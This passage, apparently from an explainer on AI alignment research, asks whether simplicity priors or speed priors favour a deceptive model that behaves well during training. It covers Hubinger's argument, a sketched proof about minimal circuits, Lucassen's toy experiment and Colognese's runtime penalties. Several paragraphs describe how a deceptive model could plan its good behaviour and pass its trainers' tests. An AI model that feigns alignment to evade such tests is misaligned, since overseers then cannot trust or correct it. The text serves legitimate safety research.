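Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and others have worried that a preference for short programs makes this more likely. A program that contained a simple goal and a general ability to plan might be shorter than one that spelled out everything the trainers wanted. It could work out that good behaviour was the best policy for now, much as the simulators in the malign-prior argument come up with their own plan. But this reasoning takes time, and a model that simply does the task can skip it, so a preference for fast programs might favour that model.

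How much a speed prior would favour the honest program depends on how many bits of penalty it adds for each doubling of running time. Suppose the honest program takes 1,000 steps per task, and the deceptive one takes 50 more but is 200 bits shorter (the figures are invented). At one bit per doubling, as in $S_{Kt}$, the extra steps add only 0.07 bits, so the deceptive program remains far more probable. The penalty would have to be about 2,800 bits per doubling to make the honest program more probable. A mild speed prior therefore doesn't protect against a deceptive program that needs only a little extra computation.

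Critics of the proposal object that a pure speed prior would favour a table of the training answers, which is equivalent to the recording. With the same invented figures, a billion-bit table that answered in 30 steps would be about five doublings faster than the honest program. It would rank first only if the penalty exceeded roughly 200 million bits per doubling of running time. A wide range of smaller penalties would rule out the deceptive program without favouring the table, so the objection is decisive only against a prior that ignores length.

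Programs that memorize part of the answer would become attractive sooner than a complete table. One reply to the objection is that partial memorization can help. A Go player with limited time does better with learned rules of thumb than by working out every move from the rules of the game, even though the rules of thumb are a step towards a table and would be useless in another game.

Hubinger has also argued against relying on speed. If a model has to handle many different tasks, the fastest program may be one that searches for a suitable method for each new task. A quick search is likely to find a simple method, so the worry about simple programs applies to that method too. He sketched a proof that if a solution to some task in a set is deceptive, one can construct a task for which the smallest circuit is also deceptive. This would refute the claim that minimal circuits are always safe,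 but it doesn't show how often deception would arise on the tasks people actually train models to do.

The problem now is to make sure that a fast search also finds fast programs. James Lucassen tried a toy model that runs many programs side by side, rather like FAST, and varied how many steps each one got before the next joined in. Small changes in the settings abruptly changed which program came out first, and he couldn't draw a general lesson from the results.

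Paul Colognese compared penalizing a model's longest running time with penalizing its average running time. Suppose a hard task needs 1,000 steps and an easy one needs 100. If the penalty depends only on the longest run, a model can use 900 extra steps on every easy task, for any kind of planning, without increasing its penalty. A penalty on the average run counts those steps too. He also pointed out that memory weakens either penalty. A model that can store its conclusions from one task to the next needs to work out a deceptive plan only once, so after many tasks the average number of steps this adds per task is close to zero.

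Apart from Lucassen's toy model, all of this is argument about idealized programs, and none of it involved training a model and checking whether it was deceptive. The experiments with random weights can't provide that evidence, because their networks spent the same time on every function. One of Colognese's proposals would make time vary by letting a network stop at an early layer and penalizing it for continuing. Researchers could then train the same network with and without the penalty. To learn about deception from the comparison, they would need a reliable way to recognize a deceptive model, which is hard to develop because such a model would have good reason to pass their tests.
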